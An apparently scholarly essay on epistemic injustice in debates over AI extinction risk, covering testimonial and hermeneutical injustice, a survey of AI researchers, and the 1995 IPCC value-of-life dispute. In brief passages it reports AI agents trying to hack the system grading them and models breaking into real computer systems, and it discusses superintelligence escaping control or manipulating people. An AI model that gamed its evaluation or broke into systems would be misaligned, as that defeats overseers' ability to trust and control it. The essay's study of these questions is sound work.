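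### Is there enough proof?

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody knows how to check. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe outcome. When the question specified loss of human control over AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. One route to disaster cannot be more likely than all routes combined, so the survey answers depend partly on how the question was worded or on who answered it. Hearers have good reason not to treat any of these figures as measurements.

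The evidence that AI systems can misbehave is much better. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That forecast goes well beyond the incident, and extinction would be a further step. The *Challenger* engineers had a stronger case because they had data on the part they expected to fail.

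A hearer may therefore believe every report of misbehaviour and still doubt that AI will kill everyone. This is an ordinary disagreement about evidence. But someone who refuses to read the reports until there is proof that AI will cause extinction is setting the kind of standard Miller objected to.

Swoboda and colleagues found that critics had made their case mostly in the media, with little rigorous academic work behind it. They reconstructed three popular arguments and tested each one.

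- The distraction argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype, lets executives dominate policy and draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues thought that ChatGPT explained the growth in investment better. They also noted that California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.
- The argument from human frailty holds that AI can cause extinction only through human failings such as recklessness, so society should work on those failings and needn't devote much to scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues replied that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter. If every possible accident counts as human failing, the claim becomes trivial.
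- The checkpoints argument holds that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, by not building it, by keeping it away from weapons or by switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubted the checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists, because such a system might manipulate people or acquire resources without their help.

Those who warn of catastrophe assume a very capable system in their reply to the checkpoints argument, and a critic could reasonably doubt that anyone will build one. People would also still have earlier chances to notice a problem and intervene, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some tests after their models broke into real computer systems in 2026. These critics have given reasons that the warners can answer, and remaining unconvinced does not treat the warners unjustly.

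### Wealth, race and sex

Some critics focus on who is giving the warnings. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse makes people ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The signatories of the 2023 open letter objected to rich white men alone deciding which threats count as existential.

A speaker's wealth may reveal a conflict of interest, and race, sex and wealth can all affect who gets on television. These are reasonable grounds for objecting to an unrepresentative panel, but they are not evidence about whether a superintelligent system would resist being switched off.

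A critic who rejects a forecast because a rich white man made it may be acting on an identity prejudice. One test is how the critic responds to similar concerns from Darlington Akogo or Cecil Abungu. If the critic takes their arguments seriously but refuses to read the same arguments from Hinton, who left Google, commercial interest is a poor explanation for the difference. The open letter does not fail this test, because its signatories were asking for a share in setting priorities.

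### Can powerful people suffer testimonial injustice?

Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice can apply to powerful speakers. Suppose a listener believes that all technology executives lie. He learns that one of them has repeatedly published test results that damaged her own company, but he still dismisses everything she says. She has suffered a testimonial injustice, even if she is rich.

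Any injustice to someone who warns of catastrophe would usually be incidental, and that person can still get a hearing from presidents. When Amodei published his essay, the heads of rival companies responded publicly. An insult from Trump may be unfair to Amodei, but it does not harm him the way the jury's prejudice harmed Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

People with less power risk more when they give warnings. The *Challenger* engineers could not stop the launch once their managers had overruled them, and Trump's threat to "Leakers" is more frightening for a junior employee than for a chief executive. But threats and restrictive contracts can silence even people whom everyone believes, so their use alone is not evidence of a credibility deficit.

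Content-focused injustice doesn't depend on who is speaking, but it doesn't seem to cover the warners either. The HIV warnings met Dembroff and Whitcomb's conditions only because officials associated the virus with gay men, an oppressed group. A warning that AI may kill everyone has no such association. A hearer who laughs at it need not be prejudiced against future generations, even if they are counted as the victims because they cannot speak for themselves.

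Price's reputation trap describes a prejudice against a subject, much like the one Fricker's journal referees had against a research method. Such a prejudice could cause incidental testimonial injustice, and it probably discouraged some scientists when the Cambridge centre began. By September 2026, Nobel laureates and the heads of the largest AI companies were discussing extinction openly, so the subject was no longer off-limits. Individual researchers may still have faced ridicule.

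If people ignore a true warning, those it could have saved suffer far more than the speaker. Price compares careless dismissal to reckless endangerment, which doesn't require prejudice. *Nature*'s editors could have been reckless with other people's lives even if they respected every scientist they criticised.

### Do famous warners get too much credibility?

Some critics think that people who warn of catastrophe get more attention than they deserve. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues wrote that catastrophe "sells too well" and that doomsayers push aside threats such as misinformation and the loss of privacy. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe make people stop worrying about these harms, but the experiments did not measure how much coverage each subject gets.

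Hinton is the most plausible example of credibility excess. He has a Nobel Prize in physics, and journalists often call him the "Godfather of AI". Samrat X and Sharma quote his comments to the BBC about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which he called "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". They then describe a broad consensus among leading researchers and executives that superintelligent AI may escape human control.

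Hinton's opinion deserves weight because he understands neural networks exceptionally well and left Google so that he could criticise it freely. But he did not give the BBC a separate calculation, so his cautious comment does not independently confirm Hubinger's figure. Fame cannot settle the question either. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

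Nobody has measured whether the press gives Hinton more credibility than his evidence warrants, or whether sceptics of similar standing get less. A measurement would also have to distinguish between audiences. Karpf notes that people who consider Amodei "the good AI guy" read his essay as responsible leadership, while people who consider him a huckster read it as more of the same. Suppose everyone starts out giving the danger a 10% probability, and a warning deserves a likelihood ratio of three. A fair listener would end at 25%. If half the audience treats the ratio as nine and the other half as one, they end at 50% and 10%. The average is 30%, close to the fair listener's 25%, even though every listener has misjudged the speaker.

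## Do the parties lack shared concepts for the dangers they describe?

Hinton and the signatories of the 2023 open letter both used "existential". He meant a danger to everyone's survival, while they included the danger to a refugee who is denied asylum because of racism at a border. If each side lacks words that the other understands, some apparent disbelief may be a failure to understand. Fricker would call that a hermeneutical injustice if the speakers' group had too little part in shaping the shared concepts. But people can also refuse to learn a concept that others have explained to them, or understand it and still disagree.

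### What counts as existential

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the standard definitions of existential risk, which come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Ord's definition covers humanity's extinction or a permanent decline in its potential to thrive. Ord also takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event".

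Both definitions require the loss to be permanent and to affect humanity, or intelligent life, as a whole. Suppose a war fought with AI weapons killed four billion people, and the survivors rebuilt civilisation within two centuries. That would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. McLaughlin (2024) writes in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* that researchers in the field study such disasters to the extent that they help explain existential risks or might contribute to them. Bostrom's definition covers a "technological arrest", in which humanity survives but never fulfils its potential. It can therefore count a future in which nobody dies early as an existential catastrophe, but not the destruction of an entire people. What counts as humanity's potential depends on values, as Cremer and Kemp argued.

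People also use "existential" for threats to a person, a community or a country. McLaughlin considers settler colonialism a clear existential risk to the indigenous communities it affected. Many people resent the focus on the whole species because indigenous groups have already suffered the cultural devastation, displacement and mass death that others fear for humanity.

Ord's definition affects how serious global warming looks. He found it "difficult to see" how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten humanity's existence, since people could still live and grow food in some places. McLaughlin objects that warming could do so indirectly, by making wars and epidemics more likely or by causing several social systems to fail together. Even if Ord is right, people whose country became uninhabitable would lose almost everything, though their loss would not meet his definition.

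### A reading from the Global South

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published an essay that applies the term to these excluded harms. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, argue that whether a hazard is existential depends on how exposed and how vulnerable people are, as well as on the hazard itself. They discuss three kinds of harm:

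- Armies from rich countries use partly autonomous weapons mainly against people in poorer ones. The essay also cites a UN report that forces in Libya had used weapons that could find targets after launch.
- Automation could end the outsourcing of work to countries with few social protections. Their example is call centres in the Philippines.
- Mining for AI hardware and the dumping of electronic waste do most damage where environmental agencies have little money.

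Singh and Vale claim that these harms already equal the predicted ones in "magnitude and moral significance", but they measure neither. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths, and they document no harm on that scale. At a probability of one in 100,000, the figure would be 80,000, and the comparison would be much closer. They might reject expected-death calculations, but then they need another way to show that the harms are equal.

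Their evidence on call centres is also thin. They cite a 2021 news report that companies used automated agents less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and might use them 35% of the time by the end of that year. These figures measure how much companies used the software, not how many people lost their jobs.

Singh and Vale make a better argument using Bostrom's own categories of existential outcome. One of these is "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal and irreparable way. They propose that this should include a future in which people avoid a hostile superintelligence, or even build a benevolent one, but in doing so cause ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations. If that misery were permanent, Bostrom would have some reason to agree. So the critics can state at least part of their complaint in the vocabulary they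 criticise.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh tries to connect the two sets of concerns. A "decisive" AI catastrophe is abrupt and usually involves a superintelligent system that escapes control. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and trust until another shock causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and governments preoccupied with their own emergencies cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although no single AI system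 set out to destroy humanity.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the world recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data and watch for danger signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, but admits that the methods still need a lot of work.

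The accumulative view gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and unemployment. It helps Singh and Vale less, because it still requires harms to end in an unrecoverable collapse. A town that AI ruined would count only as a step towards that collapse.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

People who warn of catastrophe similarly complain that other AI researchers reject their arguments without knowing the basic ideas. Severin Field tested this with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

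Field asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
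| Instrumental convergence | The tendency for very different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for predicting categories | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model which variables depend on one another | 41% |
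| Empirical risk minimisation | Fitting a model by minimising its average error on the training data | 43% |

Everyone knew the remaining term, "machine learning algorithms".

Instrumental convergence matters most to the argument about extinction. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the example of a system that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

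Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

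Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but there are several reasons to doubt this. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. The survey also included about ten safety researchers, who probably knew the terms well and were far more worried than the other respondents, so they could account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

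Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not discuss extinction. No passage had a statistically significant effect on their views. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading cannot give someone real knowledge of a subject. But the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the concepts.

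Many respondents also seem to have had the idea without knowing the term. About 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, but at most 37% knew even a little about "instrumental convergence". If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name. Most respondents (77%) also thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

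The safety researchers, in turn, knew less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning. Specialists often don't know the terms of a neighbouring speciality, and this alone does not show that anyone excluded them or refused to listen.

### Missing concepts and refused ones

Fricker's later essay *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (2016) places cases of hermeneutical injustice on a scale. Carmita Wood is at one end because, on Fricker's reading, she could not fully explain her experience even to herself. Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is at the other. A religious fanatic is stalking him, and he understands this perfectly and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police have no suitable box for it on their form.

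Some communities fall in between, because they have good concepts that outsiders do not share. In post-war Britain, for example, white people discussed whether the country would accept or reject Caribbean immigrants, while the immigrants' children thought in terms of citizenship, which they believed they already had. Fricker holds that hermeneutical injustice always involves some shortage of shared concepts, and that the hearer who fails to understand is normally not to blame.

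Other philosophers thought this excused hearers too easily. *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (Pohlhaus, 2012) used the trial of Tom Robinson to develop the idea of wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which marginalised people have already worked out suitable concepts, but members of a dominant group refuse to learn or use them and go on misunderstanding the world. In the same year, the philosopher Kristie Dotson called the wrong this refusal does to speakers "contributory injustice".

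In *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, Clanchy (2026) illustrates contributory injustice with Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*. Blake is a carpenter whose doctor has told him not to work after a heart attack. A benefits official asks whether he can walk unaided, raise his arms and dial a telephone. He can, so she concludes that he is fit to work. Both know the word "disability", but she uses it as if every disability were visible and won't listen when he tries to explain. She refuses his claim, and he later dies of a second heart attack.

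To distinguish hermeneutical from contributory injustice in the AI dispute, an investigator would need to know whether the hearer had encountered the speaker's concept and how the hearer responded to it. If the hearer has never encountered it because the speaker's group had too little influence to spread it, there may be a hermeneutical injustice for which the hearer is not to blame. A hearer who refuses to learn the concept may commit a contributory injustice. If the hearer learns it and still disagrees, neither injustice has occurred.

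The critics have concepts for the dangers they describe. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, analyses "AI colonialism" and "data colonialism", the taking of data from people's lives as a raw material for profit. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias wrote a book about data colonialism in 2019. *MIT Technology Review* has published a series on AI colonialism, so the idea has reached the technology world. But many people who build AI have probably never read about it, and Safir's figures show that institutions in the Global South have little influence over research on AI ethics. This situation resembles Fricker's case of the immigrants' children more than Wood's. José Medina argues in *Hermeneutical injustice and polyphonic contextualism* that a gap has to be judged against the several interpretive communities in a society, because a concept can be familiar to one audience and not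 to another.

Santos (2024), in *AI and the Epistemologies of the South*, makes the stronger charge that people who develop AI treat any problem they cannot state in technical terms as irrelevant or incomprehensible. That would be wilful ignorance, but his short essay gives no examples of researchers doing this. The International AI Safety Report is some evidence against the charge. It covered bias and environmental damage before narrowing its scope, so its writers clearly understood the concepts. Critics can still say that they chose the wrong priorities.

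Warners are even less likely to lack shared concepts. Governments and newspapers use "existential risk", which is far better known than "data colonialism". Dotson's idea of contributory injustice concerns marginalised speakers, but Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, argues that it can also be incidental, for instance when all the top journals in a field favour one methodology and reject work that uses another. AI safety researchers could once have had this complaint against AI conferences. Field's survey doesn't establish that they did, because people can be unfamiliar with a term without having refused to learn it.

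### Can a forecast be hermeneutically unjust?

A more basic objection is that nobody has experienced human extinction. Fricker wrote about people who could not make sense of their own social experience. Clanchy defines both hermeneutical and contributory injustice as failures to make "something about themselves" intelligible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that estimates of the risk from AI depend instead on arguments and judgements about events that have never happened. An audience that fails to grasp why someone puts that risk at 10% is therefore misunderstanding a claim about the world rather than something about the speaker.

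This objection succeeds against most of what warners might claim. Warners do have experiences that others can misunderstand. Clanchy counts moods and desires as things about a person, so Coxon's reasons for leaving Anthropic would qualify. But Coxon easily put them into words, and "gambling with our lives" is easy to understand. If people dismissed his forecast out of prejudice, testimonial injustice would describe this better. In the 2016 essay, Fricker says testimonial injustice can affect someone who offers an opinion or raises a relevant possibility, and a forecast does both.

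The objection also applies to some of what the critics say. A data worker in Nairobi who describes her job is reporting her own experience, but Singh and Vale are making a forecast, as Hinton is, when they predict that automation will destroy livelihoods. Indigenous people whose communities survived colonisation know better than most AI researchers what it is like to lose a whole way of life. Their knowledge could improve a discussion of what would count as a catastrophe or how people recover from one, but it isn't evidence of how likely AI is to cause one.

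### One town in two vocabularies

Suppose a town in the Philippines has 10,000 jobs that all pay the same, half of them in call centres for American companies. Within two years AI takes over all 5,000 call centre jobs, and the workers have no unemployment insurance.

An existential risk researcher might describe these events as follows. AI can now hold long conversations and solve customers' problems without supervision, and it learned to do so sooner than most people expected. Companies that hand over this work to AI will be tempted to hand over more important decisions too. The town has suffered badly, but humanity can recover, so this is not an existential catastrophe. The urgent question is whether people will be able to control the next generation of systems.

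This description highlights the pace of progress and a danger that extends to people who have never heard of the town, including those not yet born. It leaves out why the town depended on one industry and who made money from the change.

Someone who shared Singh and Vale's view would start with exposure and vulnerability. Foreign companies built the town's industry on low wages and dropped it when machines became cheaper. The same technology might also eliminate 5,000 jobs in an American city with 500,000 jobs and insurance that replaces 60% of lost wages. If the city's jobs also pay equally, it loses 1% of its wages, or 0.4% after insurance. The town loses 50%, which is 125 times the city's share after insurance. This account explains why the same technology can cause minor harm in one place and destroy a community in another. But it doesn't address whether anyone could control a more powerful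 system, which would also matter to the town.

Someone using Kasirzadeh's approach would also ask what happens when hundreds of towns lose their income at once. Unpaid loans might weaken the banks, and angry voters might elect a government that dismantles the courts. But if the banks and courts survived, the town's loss would not count as part of an existential risk, even though its people would be just as poor.

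The mayor now has to explain the situation to an official in Manila. Clanchy adopts the philosopher Rachel Fraser's suggestion that a concept fits a purpose if the hearer draws the right conclusions from it. If the mayor says that AI is an "existential threat", the official may think she is worried about killer robots. If she talks about "redundancies", he may assume that the workers will soon find other jobs nearby. But if she tells him that half the town's wages have gone and that young families are leaving, he will understand without learning a new concept.

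She would have more difficulty if the only money available came from an existential-risk fund whose application form asked how the problem threatened all of humanity. Clanchy uses the term "hermeneutical gatekeeping" for arrangements that require people to make something about themselves intelligible before they can get a good they need. Like Joe, the mayor would face a form that had no place for her case. A private fund would not necessarily wrong her, any more than a malaria charity wrongs people with cancer. But if the fund were the government's entire budget for harm from AI, she could fairly object that officials had chosen a definition that ruled out her town before she applied.

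Even a broader definition might not help her much. Clanchy discusses the philosopher David Ludwig's warning that powerful people may offer recognition because it is easier to give than money. The ministry could agree to call the town's loss existential without giving the 5,000 workers anything.

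## What would it take to hear every side fairly?

The fund's application form would exclude the mayor's town even if every official who read it were fair-minded. Philosophers who propose remedies for epistemic injustice disagree about whether such cases call for changing the hearer, the institution or the conversation. Anyone who assesses AI risk for other people, such as a scientific panel, a ministry or a journalist, can use something from each approach.

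### Correcting one's own prejudice

Fricker's remedy is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer with this virtue notices when prejudice may be lowering her trust in a speaker, and raises that trust to where it would have been without the prejudice. If the hearer cannot tell how much to raise it, Fricker advises her to hold her opinion more tentatively, suspend judgement or, when she has to decide, look for more evidence.

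Fricker also describes a virtue of hermeneutical justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hearer with this virtue remembers that a speaker may sound confused only because the shared language lacks the right words, and pays attention to what the speaker leaves out. An official with this virtue might have asked Carmita Wood what her "personal reasons" were.

Even a hearer who realises that he is prejudiced will find it hard to know how large a correction to make. Suppose the hearer who gave the employee's report of a concealed accident a likelihood ratio of three instead of nine, and so reached 25% instead of 50%, realises this. If he doubles the ratio he reaches 40%, and if he multiplies it by five he reaches about 63%. The right correction is to triple it, but he can't find that out by introspection.

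Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, doubts that many hearers would get even that far. She cites the philosopher Benjamin Sherman's point that people who review their own judgements usually find nearly all of them fair, since otherwise they would have changed them. People who do correct themselves usually correct too little. Carmona also sees little use in suspending judgement. Greenleaf dismissed Marge Sherwood's suspicions and left Ripley alone, and he would also have left Ripley alone if he had suspended judgement about them.

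### Changing the institution

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, agreed that individual virtue matters but argued that institutions must also be just. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, listed three causes of unfair credibility judgments that Anderson thought individuals could not fix. Some people have less access to markers of credibility, such as a good education. People also tend to favour members of their own group, and those who spend a lot of time together come to see things the same way.

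Members of an AI panel in London might trust colleagues they know, respect degrees they recognise and share assumptions from the same conferences. Each habit is fairly innocent, but together they could keep out a researcher in Kampala whom nobody on the panel dislikes. Anderson proposes integration as the remedy, which means bringing different kinds of people and institutions into the same inquiry.

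Fricker has also applied the virtue she describes to institutions. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she argues that people who cannot get a fair hearing from the police, a jury or a complaints panel cannot contest wrongs against them, and so lack political freedom.

Christman replies to Anderson that new rules work only if people accept the reasons for them. His example is affirmative action in the United States, which was less effective because many white Americans resented and resisted it. Likewise, if an AI panel admitted African members under a quota, the other members could see their seats as a diplomatic courtesy and ignore them.

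Christman adds that nobody can know in advance whether a person who claims to be misunderstood is right. Some people want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it feels alien to them, and they say doctors who refuse are not hearing them properly. Christman does not know whether they are right and thinks only a full discussion could show it. An institution therefore has to listen to a complaint before it can tell whether it has excluded someone unjustly.

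### Asking another question

Carmona's remedy is for hearers and speakers to talk more. She imagines a physics teacher, Magan, who believes that girls are not really interested in physics and suspects that Neetu, the only girl in his class, has not understood her team's presentation. Before marking her down, he asks her a question that she could answer only if she understood the whole project, and she answers it well.

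This can work even if Magan does not know he is prejudiced, since he may simply want to be able to justify his marks. Carmona thinks the same approach helps with carelessness and excessive trust. A journalist who asked Hinton how he arrived at a 10% chance of extinction could better judge how much weight to give that estimate.

Carmona also describes testimonial void, in which speakers wrong hearers by withholding information on the faulty assumption that the hearers could not use it. In Franco's Spain, for example, schools taught girls a separate curriculum to prepare them to be wives and mothers. An AI company would do something similar if it gave its test results to officials in London but not in Nairobi because it assumed that the Kenyan officials could not interpret them. Fricker's virtue would not help here, because the Kenyan officials have not said anything for the company to believe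 or doubt.

Conversations have to end, so hearers also need to know when they may stop listening. In *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, Crawford (2021) adapts a test from T. M. Scanlon's moral philosophy. A response passes if the hearer could justify it to the speaker. Applying the test means stating the general rule that the response fits, then comparing the burden of allowing that rule with the burden of forbidding it.

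Greenleaf's response fits a rule that lets hearers discount a woman's word because of prejudice against women. Sherwood has a strong reason to reject this rule, since it would shut women out of the exchange of reasons through which people test their beliefs and work out who they are. Greenleaf's best reason for keeping it, that overcoming a prejudice takes mental effort, is much weaker.

An AI panel could test its own rules in this way. The investigator of mobile-money scams in Nairobi could reasonably reject a rule that only authors at leading AI conferences may contribute to a chapter on fraud. But it would be hard for anyone to object if the panel stopped reading submissions that only repeat an argument it has already answered in public, because that would leave more time for new arguments. A prejudiced panel might guess other people's objections wrongly, so it should also ask people what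 they object to, as Carmona suggests.

### Deferring to whoever is in the room

When an assessor worried about getting this wrong lets whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group decide, it can backfire, as Táíwò explains in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. A freelance journalist called Helen had abandoned a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black, and she offered Táíwò her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor whose parents entered the United States as skilled workers. He had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind, and he writes that if he had, the two of them would probably never have been on the phone.

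Táíwò uses "elite capture" to mean the control of a group's agenda and resources by its most advantaged members. He points out that about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. If a panel on AI left every question about Africa to a computer scientist from Lagos, it would learn what a successful computer scientist thinks. She might never have met a data worker, and deferring to her would give the other panelists an excuse not to find one.

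Táíwò accepts that deference is often better than what came before it, and that the person deferred to may know more than anyone else present. But he would rather change who takes part in the discussion, or set up a new one. His example is Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in 2014. Within a month, residents reported discoloured, bad-smelling water. The state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe, and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited outside scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and exposed the poisoning.

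The residents knew that something was wrong with the water, and the scientists could test it for lead in their laboratories, so the residents did not need anyone to defer to them. Kinyarwanda speakers could work with engineers in the same way to find out when an AI model gives unsafe answers in that language.

### Four requirements of uptake

Uptake is a hearer's real consideration of what a speaker says. Taken together, these remedies suggest that an assessor who wants to give it has to do four things:

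- Seek the testimony. Ordinary habits will not bring in everyone with relevant knowledge, as Anderson argues, and the people already present may be unrepresentative, as Táíwò does.
- State it in terms the speaker accepts. The assessor writes down what the speaker is claiming and gives the speaker a chance to correct it before replying.
- Answer it with reasons. These should concern the claim itself or the speaker's knowledge of the subject, so that the speaker can examine them and reply.
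- Be open to changing the result. The assessor listens while it is still possible to change the conclusion, and can say what would change it.

An assessor can do all this and still disagree with the speaker. Speakers also don't all deserve equal weight. If an engineer who has tested an AI system reports a dangerous fault, her report might deserve a likelihood ratio of nine, while a campaigner who passes on a rumour of the same fault might deserve 1.2. A panel that used these ratios would treat both speakers fairly, and giving the rumour a nine for the sake of balance would be a mistake.

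Outsiders can check the last requirement against a panel's record. Suppose forty groups send in objections, and each objection independently has a 10% chance of justifying a change to the text. A fair panel would reject all forty only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). If a real panel rejected all forty, either the objections were weaker than assumed here or the panel was not really open to them.

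### The 1995 dispute over the value of a life

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, faced a dispute of this kind in 1995. Economists writing a chapter of its second major report had compared the cost of global warming with the cost of preventing it, which meant putting a monetary value on deaths. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that their values ranged from $1.5 million for a person in the richest countries to $100,000 for one in poorer countries.

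The economists used estimates of what people were willing and able to pay to avoid a risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $15 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent an average of one death. If people in a poorer country would pay $1 each, the total would be $100,000.

India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries rejected a summary of the chapter. They wanted one value for everyone, preferably the higher one. The Global Commons Institute, a pressure group in London, organised a protest letter and redid the cost-benefit analysis. Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called the calculations "ludicrous", according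 to The Independent.

India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995) lists Rajendra Pachauri, who worked at an Indian research institute, among the economists, so the dispute did not simply set rich countries against poor ones. India still objected despite his involvement, as Táíwò might have predicted.

Both sides gave reasons. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute said that the economists put the damage from warming at 1.5 to 2% of world output and the cost of preventing it at more than 2%, so governments would conclude that it was cheaper to do nothing. He also found that the economists had assumed that incomes in poor countries would stay low, whereas other IPCC work assumed that they would rise, and richer people would pay more to avoid dying.

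The economist David Pearce of University College London, who co-wrote the chapter, replied that the IPCC had not asked for a common value and that there was no scientific basis for using the highest one. He told Times Higher Education that the figures simply reflected how people with different incomes value risks, and that valuing everyone equally would lead countries to spend their entire national income on saving lives.

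They also disagreed about what difference a common value would make. David Pearce said that averaging the values would not change the overall conclusions much. The writers of the summary said that the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. It depends on which common value one chooses. Suppose warming would kill 1,000 people in rich countries and 9,000 in poor ones, a fifth of the world's people live in rich countries, and preventing all the deaths would cost $3 billion:

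| Value of each life | Total value of preventing the deaths | Worth $3 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $2.4 billion | No |
| $240,000 for everyone (average among those who would die) | $2.4 billion | No |
| $380,000 for everyone (average across the world's population) | $3.8 billion | Yes |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $15 billion | Yes |

Every row has the same forecast, so choosing between the rows is a value judgement. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, observes that people generally use the tools of economics to make such judgements about climate change. The delegates were mainly disputing a claim about priorities, on which the economists had no special authority.

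The Geneva meeting ended in deadlock because IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, but the governments would not accept the summary and the economists would not change the chapter. In October, governments meeting in Montreal approved a summary that reflected the reservations about unequal values, according to Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, part of its next major report, describes the alternative of applying an average value to everyone and refers to the controversy.

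The economists had refused to revise the chapter itself, which had already passed scientific and government review. A later Global Dashboard blog post, *How much is a life worth?*, claims that they had to redo their analysis, but the 1995 press reports do not support this.

The economists did rather badly on the four requirements. The government review gave critics a chance to speak, but the main objections came after it. David Pearce described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness", which the objectors would hardly have accepted as a statement of their view. He answered them with reasons, some of them good, but he also said the chapter was complete and could not be changed, so no reply could have changed it. The governments got a different summary because they had the power to block the first. Data workers in Nairobi have no such power over a report on AI, so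 they depend much more on the assessor's procedures.

### How an AI report could do better

The economists combined their forecasts and value judgements in one sum of money. An AI panel could keep them apart by stating the probability, severity and priority of each danger separately, and by recording who disagrees. With invented figures, two entries from a panel of forty might look like this:

| | People lose control of advanced AI | AI replaces most call centre workers |
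|---|---|---|
| Probability within 20 years | 24 members say 2%; 16 say 15% | All members say 80% or more |
| Severity | Possibly everyone's death | Two million people lose their main income, most of them in countries with little unemployment insurance |
| Priority | Higher for those who count every expected death equally | Higher for those who put identifiable people in present need first |
| Dissent | Three members think that nobody can estimate this probability, and gave theirs reluctantly | Five members think the entry understates the damage to whole towns |

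The average probability in the first entry is 7.2%, but none of the forty members believes that figure. Readers learn much more from both groups' views and reasons. If a warner complains that the panel has ignored the danger, readers can check whether the panel doubted the forecast or accepted it but gave something else priority. A critic in Manila can check the same thing about the call centres.

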